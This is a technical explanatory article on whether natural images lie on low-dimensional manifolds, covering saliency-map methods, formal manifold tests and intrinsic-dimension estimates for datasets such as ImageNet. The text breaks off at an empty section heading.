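# Do natural images lie on low-dimensional manifolds, and what follows for explaining image classifiers

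## Images as points, manifolds and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes. Today it is almost always a neural network. A saliency map is an image-shaped array that scores each pixel for its part in one of the classifier's decisions. People usually view the map as a heatmap and use it mainly to check the classifier. For example, a hospital with a network that reads chest X-rays may want to know whether the network responds to the lungs or to a marker in the corner of the film. A map that highlights the lungs suggests that the network responds to them, but the hospital needs to know when to trust the map.

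A saliency map's plausible look is weak evidence that it explains the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier or training data, and found the two hard to tell apart for some methods. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and recomputed the maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, did not change. With Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, two methods that build on the network's derivatives, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the data,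 and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version built on images with several objects. This weakens the case against particular methods but gives little support to judging maps by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a firmer criterion based on geometry. It rests on the manifold hypothesis, the claim that natural images (pictures of real-world things) fill only a low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays. If so, a saliency map can point along that part or away from it, and the paper proposes that a map has to point along it to explain anything.

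### Pixel space

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in pixel space, which has 150,528 dimensions. The number of dimensions of this space is called the ambient dimension, D. Every picture of this size is a point in the same space, and changing the picture slightly moves the point slightly.

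Melas-Kyriazi (2020), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*, writes that almost all images in this space look like noise. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels mostly have similar brightness, because most surfaces are much larger than a pixel. If a computer draws each pixel at random from the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, two neighbours land within ten levels of each other only about 8 per cent of the time. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has nearly 100,000 neighbouring pairs. Even a modest patch of clear sky would need thousands of these pairs to have similar brightness at once, so random drawing produces static.

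Melas-Kyriazi also points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. For example, averaging a photo of a dog with a photo of a street gives a double exposure, with the street showing through the dog. In pixel space, the average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two images, so that line leaves the set of natural images. The same usually happens with two views of one object. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) illustrates that mixing two such views produces a blur rather than the view in between.

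### One object, turned and relit

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed closely enough. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold inside three-dimensional space, since two numbers specify any position on it.

Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, define image manifolds and study them with computer models of cars, furniture and other objects. If the camera is fixed and only a chair's orientation and the light from a single small lamp vary, the picture depends on five numbers, three for the orientation and two for the lamp. The images then form a manifold of intrinsic dimension d = 5, which they call a pose-illumination manifold, in a space where D may be 150,528.

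The small d is partly due to the set-up. Beaudett and colleagues note that the set of all conceivable lighting conditions has infinitely many dimensions, and they get a small number by allowing only one point of light. d also depends on the object. A plain, evenly coloured sphere looks the same however it turns, so the manifold that Nagaraj and colleagues get from its rotations is a single point.

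If the chair turns by a tenth of a degree, subtracting the old picture from the new one gives an array the same size as the image, whose values are close to zero inside evenly coloured surfaces and large along the chair's edges. Divided by the angle, this difference converges to a tangent direction as the angle shrinks towards zero. Five such arrays, one for each number that can vary, span the tangent space at that image. Adding a small combination of them to the image gives, to first order, another picture of the same chair. The normal space contains every direction perpendicular to these five and has 150,523 dimensions. Brightening one pixel on the seat is almost purely a normal change, because turning the chair or moving the lamp never alters one pixel alone.

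This picture assumes that the tangent direction exists, but sharp edges can prevent that. If a black disc slides a small distance ε across a white page, the area that changes colour is proportional to ε. The distance between the two images is proportional to the square root of that area, so it grows like √ε. The ratio of this distance to ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, so there is no tangent. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that linear approximations are inaccurate on such manifolds even over small neighbourhoods. The result applies to idealised images of unlimited resolution. In a real camera, each sensor cell averages the light over a small square, which softens edges and makes it more reasonable to assume a tangent, but the tangent will probably predict the next image well only for movements of about a pixel.

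### Four claims under one name

Writers use "the manifold hypothesis" for claims of quite different strength, and often slide from one to another:

- Natural images are rare among pixel arrays.
- Natural images lie exactly on one smooth manifold, with d much smaller than D.
- Natural images lie near such a manifold, within some small distance.
- Natural images lie on a union of manifolds, separate pieces whose dimensions may differ.

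Melas-Kyriazi states the exact version, that the data "lie on" a manifold, whereas Bordt and colleagues write that image data concentrate around one.

Rarity is the easiest of these to establish, but it implies none of the others. Suppose natural images were all the arrays in which no pixel value falls in the brightest 1 per cent of its range. With 150,528 values, such arrays would make up 0.99 to the power 150,528 of all arrays, or about one in 10⁶⁵⁷. Yet in a typical one, every pixel value could still move up or down, so the set would have the full dimension D = 150,528. Random noise in pixel space therefore shows that natural images are rare, but it does not show how many directions they vary in. The failure of averaging rules out a flat set, but not every set of dimension D. A thick hollow shell also has dimension D, and the midpoint between two of its opposite points falls in the hole.

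The exact claim is hard to reconcile with real cameras, which add a small random error to every pixel. Repeated photographs of the chair, with nothing moved, scatter slightly in all directions of pixel space, most of them normal to the manifold. Only the "near" version is compatible with this scatter, and it is meaningful only if it specifies how near the images must be and how sharply the manifold may bend.

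A union of manifolds is the natural description for images of more than one object. If we keep the lamp fixed and rotate a chair, a plain vase and a plain sphere, the chair's images form a three-dimensional manifold. The vase's images form a two-dimensional one, because spinning the vase about its own axis changes nothing, and the sphere's images are all the same point. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the collection is not one manifold, although every piece is low-dimensional. This matters in practice for saliency maps because the tangent directions at an image depend on which piece the image belongs to and how many dimensions that piece has.

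### Four saliency methods built on the gradient

Write x for an image, x_i for its i-th pixel value and S_c(x) for the classifier's score for class c. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives

$$g(x) = \nabla_x S_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_D}\right),$$

and its purpose is to show which pixel values would change the score most if they changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, with g(x) as the weights. To draw the map they took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel.

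Such maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to outline objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and reached an error of 46.4 per cent with a network trained only on class labels. The winning entry, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9 per cent. But the maps are also speckled, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes them as noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggested that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or that the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the matter as uncertain.

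Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Input × Gradient estimates how much each pixel value contributes to the score, compared with a value of zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how it differs from the plain gradient with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor can use the gradients, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next pound. If the investor has put 1,000 pounds into the first and 10 into the second, Input × Gradient gives 1,050 and 100, the amount each contributes to the total.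 In images, if black has the value zero, the map will never highlight a black ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. Some of the sharpness of these maps may also come directly from the photograph.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

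SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image to remove variations that differ between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues measured the derivatives at a single pixel along a short line of images that a person cannot tell apart. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image correctly. They preferred the results with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little gain beyond 50 copies. Noise that strong moves the copies off any thin manifold of natural images, so the average includes the classifier's gradients on images that no camera would produce.

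Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often all black, to the image itself:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients is meant to credit pixels whose effect has levelled off by the time the input reaches x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient is also zero, even though the input raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the input 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general the pixel scores sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs was the only method of its kind to meet certain axioms.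 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. The counterexamples do not affect completeness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove uniqueness again under other sets of axioms.

### Tangent and normal parts

Each of the four formulas gives a vector of D signed numbers, which is a direction in pixel space. At an image on the manifold, any such vector splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. For the gradient,

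$$g = g_T + g_N.$$

The tangent part describes how the score responds to changes that keep the picture natural, such as turning the chair or moving the lamp. The normal part describes how it responds to changes that take the picture off the manifold, such as adding speckle to the seat. For a small step v along the manifold, the score changes by about g · v, which equals g_T · v because g_N is perpendicular to v. To first order, the normal part therefore doesn't affect the difference in score between a natural image and its natural neighbours. The split has to be applied to the signed vector, before taking absolute values or merging colour channels for display.

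Bordt and colleagues measure the balance by the fraction in tangent space, which is the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole vector. If the tangent part has length 3 and the normal part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the fraction is 0.6. For a random vector, the fraction is about √(d/D), which is roughly 0.1 for d = 10 and D = 1,024, and about 0.006 for the chair. A random vector is therefore almost entirely normal to the manifold, and a saliency map's fraction is meaningful only if it exceeds this baseline. Measured maps do exceed it, though their normal parts are usually large.

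Researchers disagree about how to interpret a large normal part. Bordt and colleagues hold that it does not count as an explanation, even where the classifier responds to it strongly, because it points towards unrealistic images that a person would struggle to interpret. This is reasonable for a radiologist, since no change in a patient would produce that pattern. But for an engineer worried about someone tampering with the pixels, the normal part may be the most useful part of the map. A large tangent part does not guarantee a good explanation either. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random vector from the tangent space looks structured but has nothing to do with the classifier, so they propose alignment with the tangent space only as a necessary condition.

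This leaves two questions. The first is whether natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, or a union of several. The evidence comes from mathematical tests, estimates of dimension from data, tests of shape, and measurements with generative models, which learn to produce new images. The second is whether, if so, the geometry can be used to judge when a saliency map is trustworthy. The evidence here comes from proofs about what training determines in a gradient, experiments on images whose manifold is known, studies that delete parts of images, and trials of explanation methods designed to stay on the manifold.

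## What a mathematical test of the manifold hypothesis requires

The claim that natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold is testable only if it restricts which manifolds are allowed. Without a restriction, no finite set of images can refute it, because a smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass through any finite set of points in a space of two or more dimensions. The same images also lie in the whole of pixel space, so a perfect fit doesn't establish the manifold's dimension.

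Whether a finite set of points counts as one-dimensional can depend on how long a curve the hypothesis allows. For example, most people would call 100 points two-dimensional if they form a 10 by 10 grid that fills a square with sides of length 1. A curve can still pass through all of them by running along the first row, making a half-circle turn just outside the square, running back along the second row, and so on. The ten rows have a total length of 10, and the nine turns, each with a radius of 1/18, add about 1.6, so the curve is about 11.6 long. The points count as one-dimensional if the hypothesis allows this curve, but not if it caps the length at 2, because neighbouring points are 1/9 apart and a curve of length 2 can pass through at most 19 of them.

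### Volume and reach

Mathematicians usually limit two properties of the manifold. The first is its volume, which means length for a curve, area for a surface and the corresponding quantity in higher dimensions. The second is its reach, the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a single closest point on it.

The grid curve has a reach of 1/18, or about 0.056, because the centre of each half-circle is equally far from every point on that half-circle, and a point midway between two rows is equally close to both. The first is a case of tight bending and the second of near self-contact. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) uses a theorem that the reach always comes from one of these two causes.

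With both limits, enough data can refute the hypothesis. A back-and-forth curve through a 100 by 100 grid in the same square is about 100 long and has a reach of about 0.005, so limits that admit the first curve exclude this one. *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) points out that without such limits, a one-dimensional manifold can be so interwoven that it looks like one of higher dimension. Limiting the reach also limits the length, because a curve with a reach of 0.056 needs a clear strip about 0.11 wide, and the square can hold only a limited length of that strip. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the same idea in higher dimensions to bound a manifold's volume from its reach.

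### The theorem of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned these limits into a formal test. They scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 and write G(d, V, τ) for the class of smooth d-dimensional manifolds in that ball that have no edges or end points, a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ. They measure how well a manifold M fits a distribution P of images by the mean squared distance

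$$L(M,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\operatorname{dist}(x,M)^2\big].$$

This makes it a test of the "near" version of the hypothesis, with an explicit figure for how near. The user chooses d, V, τ, an error ε and a permitted failure probability δ. From a random sample, the algorithm then reports one of two outcomes:

1. Some manifold in G(d, CV, τ/C) has L(M, P) ≤ Cε.
2. No manifold in G(d, V/C, Cτ) has L(M, P) ≤ ε/C.

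The reported outcome is true with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C depends only on d, and the paper gives no value for it. Its value matters because both outcomes can be true at once, in which case the algorithm may report either.

The grid shows how both outcomes can be true at once. The back-and-forth curve has two ends, so to belong to the class it must be closed by a return path about 1.3 long and smoothed slightly where the rows meet the turns. The closed curve is about 12.9 long. Suppose C were 2 and the grid were tested for V = 8 and τ = 0.1 with a very small ε. Outcome 1 allows a length of up to 16 and a reach as small as 0.05, so the closed curve makes it true. Outcome 2 concerns only curves of length 4 or less with a reach of at least 0.2, and none of those passes close to all 100 points, so it is also true. The theorem gives a definite answer only for data that fit much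 better or much worse than the user asked.

The sample must contain on the order of

$$n = \frac{N\ln^4(N/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right)$$

images. Up to a constant, N is the number of small balls that cover a manifold in the class. The ambient dimension D does not appear. In the proof, Fefferman and colleagues replace each candidate manifold with a finite cloud of N points, and then use random projections to show that the sampling error does not depend on D. If the other quantities stay the same, a test on large photographs needs no more images than a test on thumbnails.

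The dependence on d is much worse. With d = 10, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is about 10¹⁵, and n exceeds 10¹⁹ even without the logarithms. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million images, according to Melas-Kyriazi. The formula is an upper bound, so a smaller sample might be enough, but the theorem would not guarantee the answer from that sample.

Whether the bound on the sample size is independent of D also depends on the class of manifolds. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (Tamai, 2026) gives a similar two-outcome test for manifolds that are the solution sets of polynomial equations. For polynomials of degree at most k, its bound on the sample size grows like Dᵏ⁺¹. For quadratic equations (k = 2) and a small colour photograph (D = 150,528 values), that factor alone is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

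### How the algorithm works, and what it costs

The algorithm of Fefferman and colleagues first restricts its search to a subspace with about twice as many dimensions as there are images in the sample. They prove that this subspace contains a manifold that fits the images almost as well as the best one in the full space.

The algorithm then goes through a huge collection of rough scaffolds. Each scaffold is a set of overlapping cylinders, whose width is a fixed fraction of the reach and whose flat d-dimensional cross-sections follow one possible manifold. Inside each cylinder, the algorithm uses convex optimisation to find the gently curved sheet with the smallest mean squared distance to the images there. It then uses smoothly varying weights to join neighbouring sheets into one manifold. If some scaffold leads to a small enough total error, the result is outcome 1. Otherwise, it is outcome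 2.

The number of scaffolds makes this hopeless in practice. The bound on the number of arithmetic operations is

$$\exp\!\left(C\,\frac{V}{\tau^{d}}\;n\,\ln\frac{1}{\tau}\right).$$

Even if C were 1 and n only 100, the length and reach of the closed grid curve would give about 10^29,000. The theorem shows that a finite amount of data can settle a precise version of the hypothesis, up to the constants, but it does not provide a program that anyone could run on photographs.

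The paper contains no experiments, and nobody appears to have run the test on natural images since. Researchers generally assume the hypothesis and estimate d. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies its estimators to scans of the handwritten digit 1, for which it says only that the hypothesis is "believed to hold". The case for natural images therefore rests on indirect measurements.

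### A heuristic test for several manifolds

Another limitation of the class G(d, V, τ) is that all the separate pieces of a manifold must have the same dimension d. The rotated chair, vase and sphere would not qualify, because their pieces have dimensions three, two and zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that classes of images may likewise lie on separate manifolds of different dimensions.

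Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, allow the pieces to differ in dimension and to intersect. They describe their method as the first implementable one they know of for this purpose. It first estimates the dimension at each data point by taking neighbourhoods of several sizes around the point, counting the directions that account for most of the variance in each, and keeping the smallest count. It uses several sizes because curvature inflates the count in large neighbourhoods. For example, a whole sphere varies in three directions, but a small patch of it is nearly flat and varies in two. The method then groups points of equal dimension, fits pieces to each group, and rejects the fit if the data lie further from the fitted pieces than expected.

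Medina and colleagues tried this method on a sphere with a line and on a laser scan of part of the Golden Gate Bridge. Both are dense sets of points in three dimensions, where people can see the right answer. Photographs are sparse points in a space of many thousands of dimensions, so success on the bridge is weak evidence that the method would work on photographs.

This method also establishes less than the formal test by Fefferman and colleagues, which can rule out every manifold in a class with a known probability of error. A rejection here rules out only the one set of pieces that the method built, and a different set might have fitted.

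### Rounding and sensor noise

Image files round each pixel value to one of 256 levels, so only finitely many images of a given size are possible, about 10 to the power 362,500 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A smooth curve can pass through all of them, so the claim that natural images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold is trivially true of image files. Before rounding, the claim is false, because sensor noise scatters the readings in every direction of pixel space. We learn nothing about natural images from the exact claim in either case.

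The tolerance ε has to be large enough to allow for camera noise. If the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ, a noisy image lies about σ√D from the noise-free one. For σ = 2 levels and D = 150,528, that is about 780 levels, roughly as far as changing nine pixel values from black to white would move the image. A person would hardly notice the noise, because it is spread over the whole picture. When the images are scaled to fit the unit ball, the noise adds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the mean squared distance, while rounding adds about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With a much smaller ε, the test would mostly measure camera noise.

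More data may not remove this limit. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) examines the guarantee for a 2018 method by Fefferman and others that fits a manifold to noisy data. The guaranteed error never falls below a multiple of σ√D, however large the sample. The guarantee also applies only when σ√D is far smaller than the reach, so it doesn't cover bends as fine as the noise.

An experiment with real cameras shows how strongly noise can affect a measured dimension. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale models of towns and landscapes under six levels of light, with the frames aligned pixel by pixel. Nearest-neighbour estimators, which infer dimension from the distances between similar images, gave values of about 2 to 3 in daylight and 31 to 36 in the darkest setting. Because the scenes were identical, Rueff and colleagues attribute the rise to noise. They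 also take the daylight figure as support for the manifold hypothesis, but consecutive frames of a model in controlled motion would have a low dimension even if natural images in general did not.

### A model in which manifolds arise

Noise is less of an obstacle if one looks at many pixels together. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, propose a statistical model in which manifold structure appears without anyone assuming it. For image i and pixel j, the recorded value is

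$$Y_{ij} = X_j(Z_i) + \sigma E_{ij}.$$

Z_i is a hidden variable, such as the camera angle. X_j is a random function that gives the brightness of pixel j for each value of the hidden variable, and E_ij is noise. Their example is a set of 110,592-pixel photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around a circle. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most and gives each image a coordinate, or score, along each direction. The first 20 directions account for 91.5 per cent of the variance, and the scores on the first three form a bent loop that resembles the circle of camera positions.

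Their main theorem explains the loop. The expected product X_j(z)X_j(z′), averaged over all pixels, measures how similar the images at z and z′ tend to be. This average determines a fixed shape, with one point for each value of the hidden variable. As the number of images grows, and the number of pixels grows faster still, the scores of all the images approach that shape, up to scaling and rotation. The individual images remain noisy, but the noise in different pixels largely cancels when the scores are calculated from many pixels.

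Whiteley and colleagues presented a later version, *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), to the Royal Statistical Society. Wang wrote in the published discussion that the paper's central contribution was to show how low-dimensional structure can emerge from statistical dependence (*Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, 2025).

The model fits photographs only loosely. It treats the functions X_j as independent from pixel to pixel, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and brighten or darken together. The theorem also requires far more pixels than images, whereas ImageNet has more images than pixels per image. Whiteley and colleagues examine that case with simulations.

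More importantly, the model does not determine d. Under suitable conditions, the shape has the same dimension as the space of hidden variables. The car's loop is one-dimensional because the photographer changed only the angle. Nobody has a list of the variables behind all natural images, so researchers have to estimate d from the images.

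## Estimating dimension from the distances between images

The dimension of a set of points determines how quickly the number of neighbours around each point grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat sheet the number grows fourfold, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. Researchers can therefore infer d from how fast the count grows. They need only the distances between pairs of images, which they usually calculate by squaring the difference in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

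### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this rule into a formula. Take an image x and its k nearest neighbours in the dataset, at distances T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ T_k. Assume that the images around x lie on a d-dimensional manifold that is nearly flat and evenly populated out to the distance T_k. A d-dimensional ball of radius t has a volume proportional to tᵈ, so each of the k − 1 closer neighbours lies within t of x with probability (t/T_k)ᵈ. The derivative of this probability with respect to t is the density, d tᵈ⁻¹/T_kᵈ. Multiplying the densities of the k − 1 observed distances and taking the logarithm gives

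$$\ell(d) = (k-1)\ln d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln T_j - (k-1)\,d\,\ln T_k .$$

The most likely d is the one at which the derivative of this expression is zero:

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 8, 9 and 10. With k = 3, the two logarithms are ln(10/8) = 0.223 and ln(10/9) = 0.105. Their mean is 0.164, so the estimate is about 6.1. Distances of 2, 5 and 10 would give an estimate of about 0.9. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

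One image gives a very unreliable estimate, so Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all images. Even under ideal conditions, this average is too high by a factor of about (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 2 for k = 3. MacKay and Ghahramani proposed a correction in 2005, which is to average the inverses of the estimates and then invert the result:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat d(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

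If a second image has neighbours at distances 5, 9 and 10, its estimate is 2.5. The ordinary average of 6.1 and 2.5 is 4.3, and the corrected average is 3.5.

TwoNN, a related estimator, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) calculates the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for every point. In d dimensions, a fraction 1 − μ⁻ᵈ of the points should have a ratio below μ. Half the ratios should therefore be below 1.41 if d = 2, and below 1.03 if d = 26. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios, leaving out the largest tenth because a few outliers can distort the fit. Using such small neighbourhoods reduces the effects of curvature and uneven density, but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

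### Estimates for seven datasets

The most widely used figures for images come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, with the corrected averaging, to seven standard datasets:

| Dataset | Images | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
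| SVHN | House numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The estimates of ImageNet's dimension range from 26 to 43, while each image contains 150,528 values. Pope and colleagues conclude that one can describe a natural image with orders of magnitude fewer variables than it has pixels.

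Much of the variation with k may come from the formula's arithmetic rather than the geometry of the images. In six of the seven datasets, the estimate at k = 3 is 0.61 to 0.68 times the estimate at k = 5. Computer-generated images that vary in only two ways give a ratio in the same range. For these images, Pope and colleagues report estimates of 1.1 at k = 3, 1.7 at k = 5 and 2.2 at k = 20, though under ideal conditions the formula should give about 2 for every k.

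An extra factor of (k − 2)/(k − 1) would explain this, since it equals 1/2 at k = 3 and 3/4 at k = 5. Levina and Bickel suggest dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 to remove the bias of single estimates, and combining that with the corrected average would introduce this factor. Pope and colleagues give the formula with k − 1 and attribute the rise to a bias that grows with k, so this explanation is only an inference from their numbers. If it is right, the ImageNet estimates without the extra factor should fall from about 52 at k = 3 to 45 at k = 20.

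The choice of estimator affects the result more than the choice of k. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 21 with maximum likelihood at k = 5, 11 with TwoNN, 7 with a method based on distances through a network of neighbours, and 96 with GeoMLE, which tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. TwoNN gave the handwritten digits a higher dimension than the CIFAR photographs. Pope and colleagues also tested the estimators on images whose dimension they could control, and preferred maximum likelihood because the other three did badly.

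### A check on generated images

Pope and colleagues made these images with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to produce images by training against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. BigGAN's generator turns a latent vector of 128 numbers into an image. Pope and colleagues fixed 118 of these numbers at zero and drew the other ten at random. The generator's simple operations cannot raise the dimension, so the resulting set of images has at most ten dimensions, however varied the images look.

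For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimate settled around 10 as the number of images grew. It stayed lower for some other classes. Pope and colleagues suggest that the generated images of coffee have fewer than 10 dimensions.

This check is reassuring for dimensions of about 10, but the estimates for ImageNet are several times higher. In an appendix, Pope and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 basenji images with different numbers of free entries. At k = 20, the estimates were 11.8 for 8 free entries, 19.0 for 16, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The first two estimates exceed the number of free entries, which is the largest possible dimension, and the last two are nearly equal although the number of free entries doubled.

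The generator may use only some of its 128 directions, which would explain part of the levelling off. ImageNet also has over a hundred times more images, which should raise the level at which estimates level off. Even so, the check leaves open the possibility that an estimate of 43 means a dimension of several hundred.

### Dimension and the number of training images

If intrinsic dimension describes something real about images, it should affect how many examples a classifier needs. Pope and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to distinguish generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and had 16, 32, 64 or 128 free entries. With more free entries, the network needed more training images to reach a given error on new ones. They then kept 128 free entries and varied the image size from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, which made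 little or no difference to the number of training images needed.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because Pope and colleagues enlarged the images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats pixels and so gives the network nothing new to learn. In the first result, the network may have needed more examples because extra free entries make the dogs look more varied, rather than because they raise the dimension.

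The pattern was similar but less regular for real images. Pope and colleagues drew pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and resized all the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training images, but some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than expected from their estimated dimensions. They conclude that dimension is one of several influences on how many training images are needed.

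Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, found a similar pattern for models that generate images. They used BigGAN to make training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images with either 10 or 100 free entries, and trained a diffusion model on each set. At every size, the model trained on images with 10 free entries matched held-out images better. They used generated images because, as they note, it is difficult to estimate the dimension of natural images directly.

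### A number for any data

The maximum-likelihood formula gives an estimate for any set of distinct points, whether or not they lie on a manifold, as another experiment by Pope and colleagues shows. They scaled, shifted, rotated and sheared a fixed collection of letters in various fonts. Before any transformation, the collection was finite and so had dimension zero, but the estimate at k = 5 was 3.2. It rose to 9.4 when all four kinds of transformation were in use. The estimates increased with the added variation, but they were too high.

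A low estimate does not prove that the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold either, because a small sample may not reveal dimensions in which the data vary only slightly. Levina and Bickel simulated a five-dimensional cloud of points clustered tightly around a line. With 100 points, the cloud looked like a line, but with 2,000 it began to fill the space around the line.

Images may well behave like this cloud, because they vary much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine texture. If the texture varies by less than the usual distance between neighbours, it has little effect on the estimate. The method therefore supports, at best, the "near" version of the manifold hypothesis, with a tolerance that depends on the number of images in the dataset.

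The low estimates still show that natural images are arranged much more unevenly in pixel space than random static. By a rough calculation, 1.2 million images of static, at ImageNet's size, would have an estimated dimension of about 3,000, because the distances between them are almost all the same. That is far below the true dimension of 150,528, but about 70 times the highest estimate for ImageNet.

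The average also hides differences between groups of images. Levina and Bickel assume that all the data come from one manifold. If the dimension differs from class to class, as later work suggests, the average may not match the dimension of any class.

### Too few images

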